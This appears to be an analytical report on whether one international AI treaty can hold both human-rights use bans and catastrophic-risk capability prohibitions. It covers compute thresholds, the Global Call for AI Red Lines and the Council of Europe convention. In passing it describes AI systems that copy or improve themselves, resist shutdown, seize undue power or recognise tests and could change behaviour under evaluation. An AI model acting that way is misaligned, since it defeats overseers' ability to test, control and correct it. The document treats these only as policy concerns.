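# Whether one international AI treaty can contain both human-rights use bans and catastrophic-risk prohibitions

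## Two kinds of AI prohibition and what a single treaty would have to do

Proposals for international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) contain two kinds of prohibition. A use ban forbids a purpose or practice, whatever AI system carries it out. For example, a treaty might forbid governments to use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their conduct and granting or refusing them services accordingly. A capability prohibition forbids building, training or releasing an AI system above a stated level of capability, compute or dangerous behaviour, whatever the system is for. For example, a treaty might forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations by which a model learns from data. The term "red line" covers both kinds. Use bans mostly serve human rights and capability prohibitions mostly serve to prevent catastrophe,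 and it is an open question whether one treaty can contain both.

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would prohibit every training run above that size, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs alone. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is already over the limit. They want to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

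A treaty binds states, so both rules are formally addressed to governments, but in practice they restrain different people. The ban on social scoring restrains a government's own ministries and police, so the state is the most likely offender. The company that built the model may have done nothing wrong, since a general-purpose model that drafts letters can also rank citizens. The training limit restrains AI developers and the owners of large computing facilities. The government's main duty is to police them, although it might also run a secret training project of its own.

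The victims differ too. Social scoring harms the residents of the state that practises it. A neighbouring government may disapprove, but its own citizens lose nothing, so it has little selfish reason to press the matter. A model that escapes human control threatens people everywhere, including those whose governments had no say in its training, so every state has a direct stake in every other state's compliance. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt must extend to all countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A ban on social scoring, by contrast, does some good even if only one state keeps it.

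The two kinds of prohibition also differ in timing. Social scoring harms people while it runs, and a court can often identify them and repair part of the damage by ordering officials to delete the ratings and pay the lost benefits. The harm that a training limit guards against may never happen, but if it did, there might be no court left to order a remedy. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that evaluators can test a capability before release, whereas authorities can enforce a limit on use only after misconduct or harm. A civil-society post on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, similarly argues that fines and criminal sentences can address some harms but cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control.

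This last contrast is one of degree, and it depends on how likely a catastrophic loss of control is, which experts dispute. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Some of the harms that use bans target are also lasting. For example, a patient who missed treatment because of a low score cannot get the lost months back. Scher and colleagues also count mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the large-scale risks of advanced AI, because they could support extreme concentrations of power. They rank these risks below a takeover by AI systems because humanity would probably survive them.

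Both kinds of prohibition can cover the same subject, as the OECD post illustrates with surveillance. One rule forbids people to use AI for mass surveillance in public spaces but leaves systems capable of it on the market. Another requires developers to build systems that cannot carry out such surveillance even when a user asks for it.

National AI prohibitions have so far mostly addressed uses. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, and none of the 127 defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The sample leaves out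 the United States and China, where most frontier development happens, so the counts do not describe the world's law as a whole. Still, negotiators could borrow wording for use bans from several legal systems, but they would have to write much of a list of capability prohibitions from scratch.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

One campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, already covers both kinds of prohibition. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley launched it in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90.

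The organisers' examples of forbidden uses run from handing nuclear launch authority to AI, through lethal weapons without meaningful human control, to social scoring and mass surveillance. They also include AI that passes itself off as human, the generation of child sexual abuse material, and the manipulation of large populations by systems more persuasive than human experts. Their examples of forbidden behaviours are capability prohibitions, and there are four of them:

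- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks;
- the deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction;
- the development or deployment of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation;
- the development of systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them.

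The persuasion example belongs partly to each list, since it applies only to systems above a certain ability and only when someone uses them to manipulate.

These are all examples. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the choice to governments, in talks between diplomats and scientists. A human rights lawyer and a researcher worried about extinction can both sign the Call without agreeing on which prohibitions come first, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that governments would accept a treaty containing both kinds of prohibition.

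The campaign's workshops give some reason for doubt. The organisers report that the same six domains came up at every workshop: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Human rights is not a separate domain. When Schwab and colleagues sorted their national prohibitions under these six headings, nine of the twelve provisions on surveillance fitted none of them, and eight of those nine came from the EU's AI Act. The list thus has no heading for the use bans with the most binding law behind them, although Schwab and colleagues note that the campaign does name mass surveillance among its examples.

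The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations by then, or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch them. On 23 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

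The organisers want any eventual treaty to have a clear list of prohibitions, robust verification (gathering and judging evidence of whether a party keeps its obligations), and an independent body to oversee implementation. The practical difficulty is that a treaty with both kinds of prohibition would need each of these to work for both.

In the treaty's list of prohibitions, a definition of social scoring can stand for decades, but a compute limit goes out of date as better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer calculations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one draft whose parties would meet at least once a year to review the limit, and other researchers who suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. The two kinds of prohibition also need different verification. Inspectors can locate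 and count the thousands of expensive, specialised chips that frontier training needs, but counting them doesn't show whether a welfare ministry is scoring its claimants. The independent body would therefore need both engineers with access to data centres and people able to hear complaints and judge a government's treatment of its citizens.

### How states make a treaty

States' delegates first negotiate and adopt a treaty's text, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. The treaty then opens for signature. A state that signs declares that it intends to join, and international law then obliges it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state formally accepts the treaty's full obligations by ratifying it, usually after its parliament has approved it. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it to meet the condition in its text, and only states that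 have ratified it are then parties.

A government can stop at any step toward joining a treaty. For example, fifty-seven states negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention, and ten states had signed it by late 2024, a few months after it opened for signature, according to ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance*.

The two kinds of prohibition may need different conditions for entry into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, from any states, and took effect in 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A use ban could take effect with a handful of willing states. A training limit without the United States and China would restrain hardly anyone who trains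 frontier models, so its drafters would have good reason to require both to ratify. In a single treaty, the use bans would then have to wait for those two ratifications as well, unless the text let the two parts take effect separately.

Many international texts skip this procedure. Lawyers use the term soft law for resolutions, recommendations, codes of conduct and voluntary standards, which set out what governments or companies ought to do without creating a legal duty to do it. One example is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. Governments can usually agree on such a text faster, partly because a state that ignores it risks at most embarrassment rather than a breach of international law. The difference in consequences can be smaller in practice. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an international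 organisation that would certify states against common AI standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Those restrictions could hurt an uncertified state more than many treaties do, and the scheme could begin without a treaty.

### Three ways to arrange the prohibitions

Governments that want both kinds of prohibition in binding law could write one treaty containing both lists. A state that ratified it would accept both, except where the text allowed it to opt out.

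Negotiators could instead write a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed rules to later instruments, usually called protocols. The UN climate convention works this way. Social scoring could go into one protocol and training limits into another, and if the protocols were optional, each would bind only the states that joined it. Villalobos and Maas examine this design for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024). According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary, they argue that a framework can set precise duties where there is political will and technical certainty, and looser ones elsewhere. Villalobos and Maas also see a risk that a framework becomes too broad to achieve much, and advise negotiators to list the intended protocols, with timelines, at the outset. A framework is a combined instrument, as the single treaty is, but states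 would have to accept less at once.

Governments could instead negotiate separate treaties, each with its own members and its own supervisory body (the committee, court, conference or agency that reviews compliance). If one set of talks failed, the other could continue. Guterres already treats lethal autonomous weapons as a separate subject. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 he asked the Security Council to work toward a general framework for AI risk and, in the same speech, repeated his call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument on those weapons.

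The best argument for putting both kinds of prohibition in one treaty is legitimacy. A training limit needs the cooperation of nearly every state, and most states train no frontier models. They would be accepting chip controls and inspections to guard against a danger that some of them may think remote. A treaty that also protected people from scoring and surveillance would address harms they already know, and critics would find it harder to dismiss as a way for the leading AI powers to keep their lead. A broad treaty would have an audience. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

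The argument for separate treaties starts with enforcement. The two kinds of prohibition need different methods, because chip inspectors cannot detect social scoring and a court that compensates victims afterwards cannot stop a dangerous training run. States also have different interests in the two subjects. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, concluded around the time the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two governments might accept limits on each other's most dangerous systems but still refuse any outside judgement of how they monitor their own populations. If one treaty covered both subjects, that refusal would also block the training limits.

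## Defining prohibited AI by its use or by its capability

A use ban on social scoring has up to five parts: the actor it binds, the purpose it prohibits, the people it protects, the effect on them, and the exceptions. An offender can exploit each part. If the ban binds only public authorities, a ministry can buy its scores from a private company. If it depends on purpose, officials can call the scoring fraud detection. If it protects only residents, it leaves out migrants at the border. If it requires an effect, such as the loss of a benefit, a claimant has to prove that the score caused the loss. Without that requirement, the ban could cover school grades and credit ratings.

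Arms-control treaties sometimes use the same technique. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently in combat, so it doesn't cover a range-finder that happens to blind a soldier. Scher and colleagues point out that this wording doesn't stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. This gap hardly matters for lasers, which can't blind anyone while in storage, but it would matter for an AI system that could do harm before anyone decided to use it.

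A major advantage of a use ban is that it applies to simple statistical models as much as to frontier ones, so nobody can avoid it by making a system smaller or cheaper.

### A capability definition in numbers

Drafters of a capability prohibition need a way to measure danger. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They settled on limiting compute instead because a developer can estimate it in advance.

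The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test. It therefore presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the draft's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they intended.

Besides the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and the approval requirement above 10²² FLOP, the draft limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall those copies. The 10²³ limit would at least stop people from improving them much.

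The counting rules close some obvious loopholes. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) count as training. A developer who calculates with less precise numbers gains no extra allowance, because the draft counts whichever is higher, the actual number of operations or its equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic. But letting a finished model reason for longer uses no training compute, so the limits don't cover any ability a developer gains that way.

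The lower threshold also spares hobbyists. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less room for dispute than a descriptive one. Unlike the 150-kiloton limit, however, a compute limit goes out of date.

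### Why the number ages

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several similar estimates, of about three to four times a year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after *t* years achieves what would take *gᵗ* × 10²⁴ FLOP today. With *g* = 3, the permitted run after four years matches one 81 times as large today. A few months later, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, matches one at the prohibition line today.

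The true rate may be much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted lines through the models that reached each level of a capability index with the least compute. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after the main training run. At those rates, unapproved runs would match today's prohibited ones within about fourteen to twenty months.

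Ageing may be slower under a treaty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale, so a cap on scale would lose part of that benefit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combined, these gains come to a little under twofold a year. However, their runs stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP and left out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. A treaty that tried to slow ageing by restricting research would have to cover work on data as well as algorithms, as the MIRI draft does.

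The newest evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

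That doesn't mean a compute limit now becomes outdated seven times as fast. Loss falls when training becomes more efficient, but also when a developer uses more compute, which a FLOP limit would catch. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, part of the drop in loss came from growth that a treaty would have blocked. The published losses don't show how large that part is, but they do show that two years without such a drop don't guarantee a third.

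Someone must therefore keep revising the number. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may change a limit at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change, so one government could keep an obsolete limit in force by refusing to lower it.

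### Loss, tests and behaviour as substitutes

A limit on loss would not become outdated in the same way, because measured loss reflects efficiency gains. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could better understand and monitor their models.

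But loss doesn't capture post-training, as Kaplan (2026) notes for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to post-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models and estimated that capability at a fixed loss still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov doesn't assume this result applies to the leading companies, but if it does, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of capability gains.

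Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite measured loss but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was meant to evade the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as part of a wider set of measures. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods and saving them for later. A state that withdrew from a treaty with such a limit could use those methods to advance very quickly.

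Drafters could instead define the prohibited system by what it does. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of meetings among scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), takes this approach. Its limits on self-copying, self-improvement and cyberattacks resemble the Global Call's and concern what a system can do. Another red line is that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power". A system breaks that rule only by acting, and somebody must then decide what "unduly" means.

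A rule about abilities depends on tests, which are less reliable than they sound. Abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of how models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looks fake. This doesn't prove that models behave differently when tested, but a model that recognises that its behaviour is being tested could change it.

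Self-improvement is even harder to establish. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it reported that much of the evidence allowed several readings, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the share below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have expanded the computing power for its experiments. A tribunal applying a ban on AI that significantly improves itself would face the same dispute, probably with worse access.

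### Two sample clauses and four cases

Here is a use ban in one sentence:

> No public authority or person acting for one shall use an AI system to steer people's votes by exploiting their personal data, or to identify people in public places except to find a named person under a court order.

And a capability prohibition:

> No one shall train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or develop or release one that can, without human direction, copy itself onto other computers or break into them.

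Suppose both apply only to conduct after the treaty takes effect. The persuasion system needs two rows because the answer depends on who runs it and which model it uses.

| Case | Use clause | Capability clause |
|---|---|---|
| City-wide face-recognition network run by the police | Applies | Does not apply |
| Unreleased frontier model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Does not apply | Applies |
| Persuasion system that a ministry aims at voters, using their personal data and a new model above the limit | Applies | Applies |
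| Persuasion system that a private consultancy runs on a small model | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Autonomous hacking agent | Does not apply | Applies |

Face recognition needs only a small, specialised model, and Scher and colleagues want to narrow their definition of AI to exclude image recognition. The use clause does apply, but its exception weakens it, because finding one named suspect requires the cameras to compare every passer-by with a photograph. A police force that always had one valid court order could keep the whole network running.

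The unreleased model has harmed nobody and has no users outside the company, so a use ban would not apply to it. If the developer reached the same ability with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, only the behavioural half of the capability clause could apply, and only if somebody tested the model for copying and hacking. A model that was dangerous in some other way would fall under neither clause.

With the ministry's persuasion system, the ministry breaches the use clause and the developer breaches the training limit. If the ministry built the system on a model released before the treaty, only the use clause would apply. The consultancy breaches neither provision. A wider list of actors would cover it, but the drafter would then have to distinguish it from an ordinary campaign that uses AI to write leaflets.

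The capability clause covers the hacking agent however little compute was used to build it. It also covers the tool a security firm uses to test a client's network, because the clause depends only on what a system can do. An exemption for authorised testing would solve this by making the capability prohibition depend partly on purpose. A government that used the agent to hack dissidents' phones would not breach the use clause, because its drafter considered only public places and elections.

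### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines purpose and danger in one definition. It treats every toxic chemical and its precursors as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

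A waterworks may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but an army that fills shells with it breaks the convention. If a chemist invents a new nerve agent as a weapon, the ban covers it without an amendment. The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest schedule, even for permitted purposes.

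An AI version might forbid anyone to develop, hold or use an AI system unless it is for a permitted purpose and its type and scale fit that purpose. If manipulating voters is not a permitted purpose, the ban would now cover the private consultancy. It would also let the security firm keep its testing tool while forbidding a criminal to hold the same one. For systems with one evident purpose, this wording is better than either sample clause.

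The Chemical Weapons Convention includes law enforcement in its list of permitted purposes. An AI treaty that copied this list would allow the police camera surveillance that human-rights advocates most want to stop. Negotiators would have to argue over each permitted purpose, and the governments that run such camera networks would take part in the negotiations.

The criterion of intended purpose works even less well for a frontier model. The developer can honestly claim to intend thousands of lawful uses, yet the same model can write code for a cancer researcher and for a criminal. A small dye works has no need for tonnes of a nerve-agent precursor, so a chemical inspector can treat quantity as a clue to purpose. An AI inspector can infer hardly anything from the scale of a training run, because a larger run usually makes a general-purpose model better at lawful work too, and one copy can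 serve every purpose at once.

The developer's intention also doesn't matter if the danger is loss of control. A stock of nerve agent kept for research can leak, but it can't copy or improve itself, as an AI system might. And the developer can't easily show in advance that a model's type fits its purpose. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but that this is not true of frontier AI.

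Drafters could borrow the schedules as well as the criterion. The purpose test would govern uses, and a schedule would limit training compute regardless of purpose, much as the one-tonne limit restricts the most dangerous chemicals. One article could then hold both kinds of prohibition, but as two separate rules, and only the schedule would restrain general-purpose models. The MIRI draft comes close to this, but it starts with a ban based on scale and then lets the head of its technical body exempt activities that seem safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. However, a medical model trained on general text with 10²⁵ FLOP could probably write software too, so the official granting the exemption would still have to test its capabilities.

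## What the Council of Europe convention and the UNESCO recommendation cover and exclude

Governments have already agreed on two international texts about AI and human rights. The first is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention will bind its parties once it is in force, but it doesn't ban any use of AI. The second is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. This non-binding text opposes any use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

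The convention defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition covers both a face-matching program and a frontier model. The convention's obligations apply throughout a system's life cycle. The explanatory report issued with the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) lists model building, fine-tuning and testing among the stages of that cycle. The report helps to interpret the convention but is not binding.

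The convention covers only activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Taken literally, this could include catastrophic risks, since a model that killed people would interfere with their right to life, but the drafters seem to have meant something narrower. According to the explanatory report, the convention stays within the Council's mandate, does not regulate AI technologies as such and creates no new human rights. Its aim is for governments to apply the rights they already recognise to AI.

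### Public authorities and companies

Article 3.1a applies the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The explanatory report defines "public authority" to include everything from a town council to a supranational body, as well as any private person who exercises official powers. The convention also covers contractors and public procurement. A ministry therefore can't avoid the convention by buying social scores from a company, as it could under a use ban that named only public authorities.

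Article 3.1b covers all other private actors, including the companies that develop most frontier AI. Each party must address the risks from their activities in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time. The explanatory report adds that a party need not pass new laws and may rely on voluntary measures. A government could therefore cite its AI companies' safety pledges, provided they actually addressed risks to human rights. It could not use this freedom to reduce its duties under other human-rights treaties.

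The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three declarations on how the convention will be carried out for companies. Norway will apply the main obligations to them. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, for companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead.

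A developer would thus face different rules under the same treaty depending on the country. This weakness is tolerable for a use ban, because a welfare ministry can't move its claimants abroad. But a company could avoid a training limit with the same flexibility by moving the training run to a country with looser rules.

### National security, research and defence

Under Article 3.2, a party need not apply the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. Other treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, already impose these duties.

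The explanatory report also narrows the exclusion. The convention still covers a dual-use system, which serves both national security and other purposes, insofar as it is intended for those other purposes. It also covers ordinary police work, even against threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. But neither the convention nor the explanatory report defines national security, and the government that runs a system will be the first to judge whether the exclusion applies. The exclusion depends on the activity rather than on who carries it out, so it extends to an intelligence service's private contractors.

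Article 3.3 of the convention excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless developers test a system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For example, a company that tried out an unfinished hiring tool on real applicants would probably lose the exclusion. The explanatory report adds that once a system becomes available, it should in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development. Developers therefore have some reason to follow the convention's principles while training a model they plan to release, but much less if they plan to keep the model to themselves.

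The research exclusion does not affect two other provisions. Article 13 encourages governments to set up controlled environments for testing AI under official supervision. Under Article 25.2, parties are to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research. A government could use this provision to share a warning about an unreleased model, but it would not oblige the developer to stop.

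Article 3.4 excludes matters relating to national defence from the convention entirely, without the conditions attached to national security. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. According to the explanatory report, other international law still applies to military AI. Because the exclusion comes from the statute, a treaty negotiated elsewhere, for example at the United Nations, would not have to include it.

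### A duty to consider a ban

Article 16.4 is the only provision about prohibitions in the Council of Europe convention. Each party must assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on certain uses of AI where it considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party may conclude that no ban is necessary. The convention's conference of the parties can recommend how to apply the article but can't impose a ban.

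The wording may require even less than that, because the duty concerns uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights. A government that sees nothing wrong with social scoring could argue that it has nothing to assess. CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* (2024) predicted that bans would differ between countries, since EU states would have to prohibit social scoring under the AI Act while others might not.

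Article 16.4 covers only uses, so it wouldn't prompt any government to consider a limit on AI training either. A party can still adopt one, because Article 22 lets parties give people more protection than the convention requires.

### How the text changed in negotiation

The negotiating committee met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The committee included the Council's member states, the EU and eleven other states, among them the United States, Japan and Israel. Representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The early drafts were much stricter than the final text.

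| Text | Bans | Companies | Research | Security and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Bans social scoring and some biometric uses | Same general scope as public authorities | Included | Excludes defence |
| January 2023 | Requires a legal power to ban certain applications | Same general scope as public authorities | No exclusion | Excludes defence |
| December 2023 | Requires mechanisms for a ban, in disputed text | Rival options | Rival options | Excludes defence; rival options on national security |
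| Final text, May 2024 | Requires an assessment of the need for a ban | Each party chooses how to address the risks | Excluded until a system is available, with an exception for risky tests | Excludes defence; parties may leave out national security |

The committee's chair proposed the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022). Its Article 14 banned public authorities from using AI with biometrics to identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. It also banned social scoring that decided access to essential services, if the score led to unjustified treatment or to a penalty in a part of life unrelated to the data. A final clause banned any other use by public authorities that was incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, had no legitimate aim and was not necessary in a democratic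 society.

The biometric ban had no exception for serious crime or a court order. Taken literally, it would also have stopped border police from using gates that match travellers' faces to their passports. The ban on social scoring was narrower, since it applied only to cases involving both an essential service and a particular kind of harm.

The 2022 draft also required governments to be able to ban AI systems that posed unacceptable risks to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, if nothing else could reduce those risks. National authorities would have needed procedures for banning a system's design and development as well as its application. This was the closest any of these drafts came to prohibiting a capability. But authorities would have judged the risk by a system's concrete applications, so a developer that had not yet chosen an application might have escaped a ban.

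Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) dropped the list of bans and required only that national authorities be able to ban "certain applications" when they thought it appropriate and necessary. The change suggests that the chair no longer thought the list a workable basis for negotiation. It doesn't mean that governments went back on a commitment, because the original list had been the chair's proposal.

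The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft (Council of Europe, 2023) set out the disagreements over the convention's scope. One option applied the convention to every AI activity that could interfere with human rights, whoever carried it out. Another applied it in full to public authorities but asked governments only to take appropriate steps on private entities. A third covered both but let governments address private risks gradually. The final text is closest to the version that treated companies separately. One proposal would have expressly included research, while another would have protected any research that complied with national law.

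Three of the four options on national security limited the exclusion or restriction to "essential" national security interests, a word that the final text drops. The same three applied only "if" the activities complied with international law, whereas the final article says "with the understanding that" they do. The older wording would have supported an argument that a government loses the exclusion when its surveillance breaks human-rights law, and the final wording makes that argument harder. But governments that wanted the widest freedom did not get the option protecting whatever measures a party "determines are necessary", which would have left more to their own judgement.

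The December draft doesn't identify the governments behind each option, and the three later declarations are only indirect evidence. Norway and the EU evidently accept obligations on companies, while Ukraine's choice may reflect the state of its own law as much as its position in the talks. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) presented a joint civil society statement calling for a broad scope and no blanket exemptions for national security or defence. The campaigners got less than they asked for on both counts. CircleID describes scope as the most contentious issue throughout the negotiations.

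### Three cases

The convention covers police face recognition, because the police are a public authority and ordinary law enforcement is not excluded. A party whose police used a network of face-recognition cameras would have to protect people's privacy and assess the network's risks. It would also have to give people whose rights the network significantly affected enough information to challenge it and a way to complain. If the government considered the network incompatible with human rights, it would have to assess whether a ban was needed. But it could meet all these duties and still keep using the cameras.

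The case gets harder if the operator also uses the same cameras to look for foreign agents. The convention would apply to the search for burglars but not necessarily to the search for foreign agents. One scan of a passer-by's face may serve both searches, since the software can compare it with several watchlists at once. A court would have to decide which purpose the operator had, and the government might refuse to disclose the second watchlist.

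An intelligence service's use of AI to monitor a whole population's messages could fall outside the convention under Article 3.2. The service would still have to respect the human-rights treaties that bind its government, and the convention's preamble opposes arbitrary or unlawful surveillance. But the convention would not require the government to assess the AI system's risks. If the service gave the system to the tax office to look for undeclared income, the convention would cover that use, because tax collection is not normally a matter of national security.

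The convention's research exclusion probably covers a private laboratory's unreleased model during training, even if the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A dangerous ability alone doesn't trigger the exception for risky tests, which depends on how developers carry out a test. The exception would apply if, for example, engineers let the model attack a hospital's live network. The convention doesn't explain whether a model has been "made available for use" if the company's own staff use it every day but the company never sells it. If internal use counts, the research exclusion ends long before public release. Even then, a party that had chosen "other appropriate measures" could leave the company with only voluntary commitments.

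### What the exclusions mean for catastrophic risk

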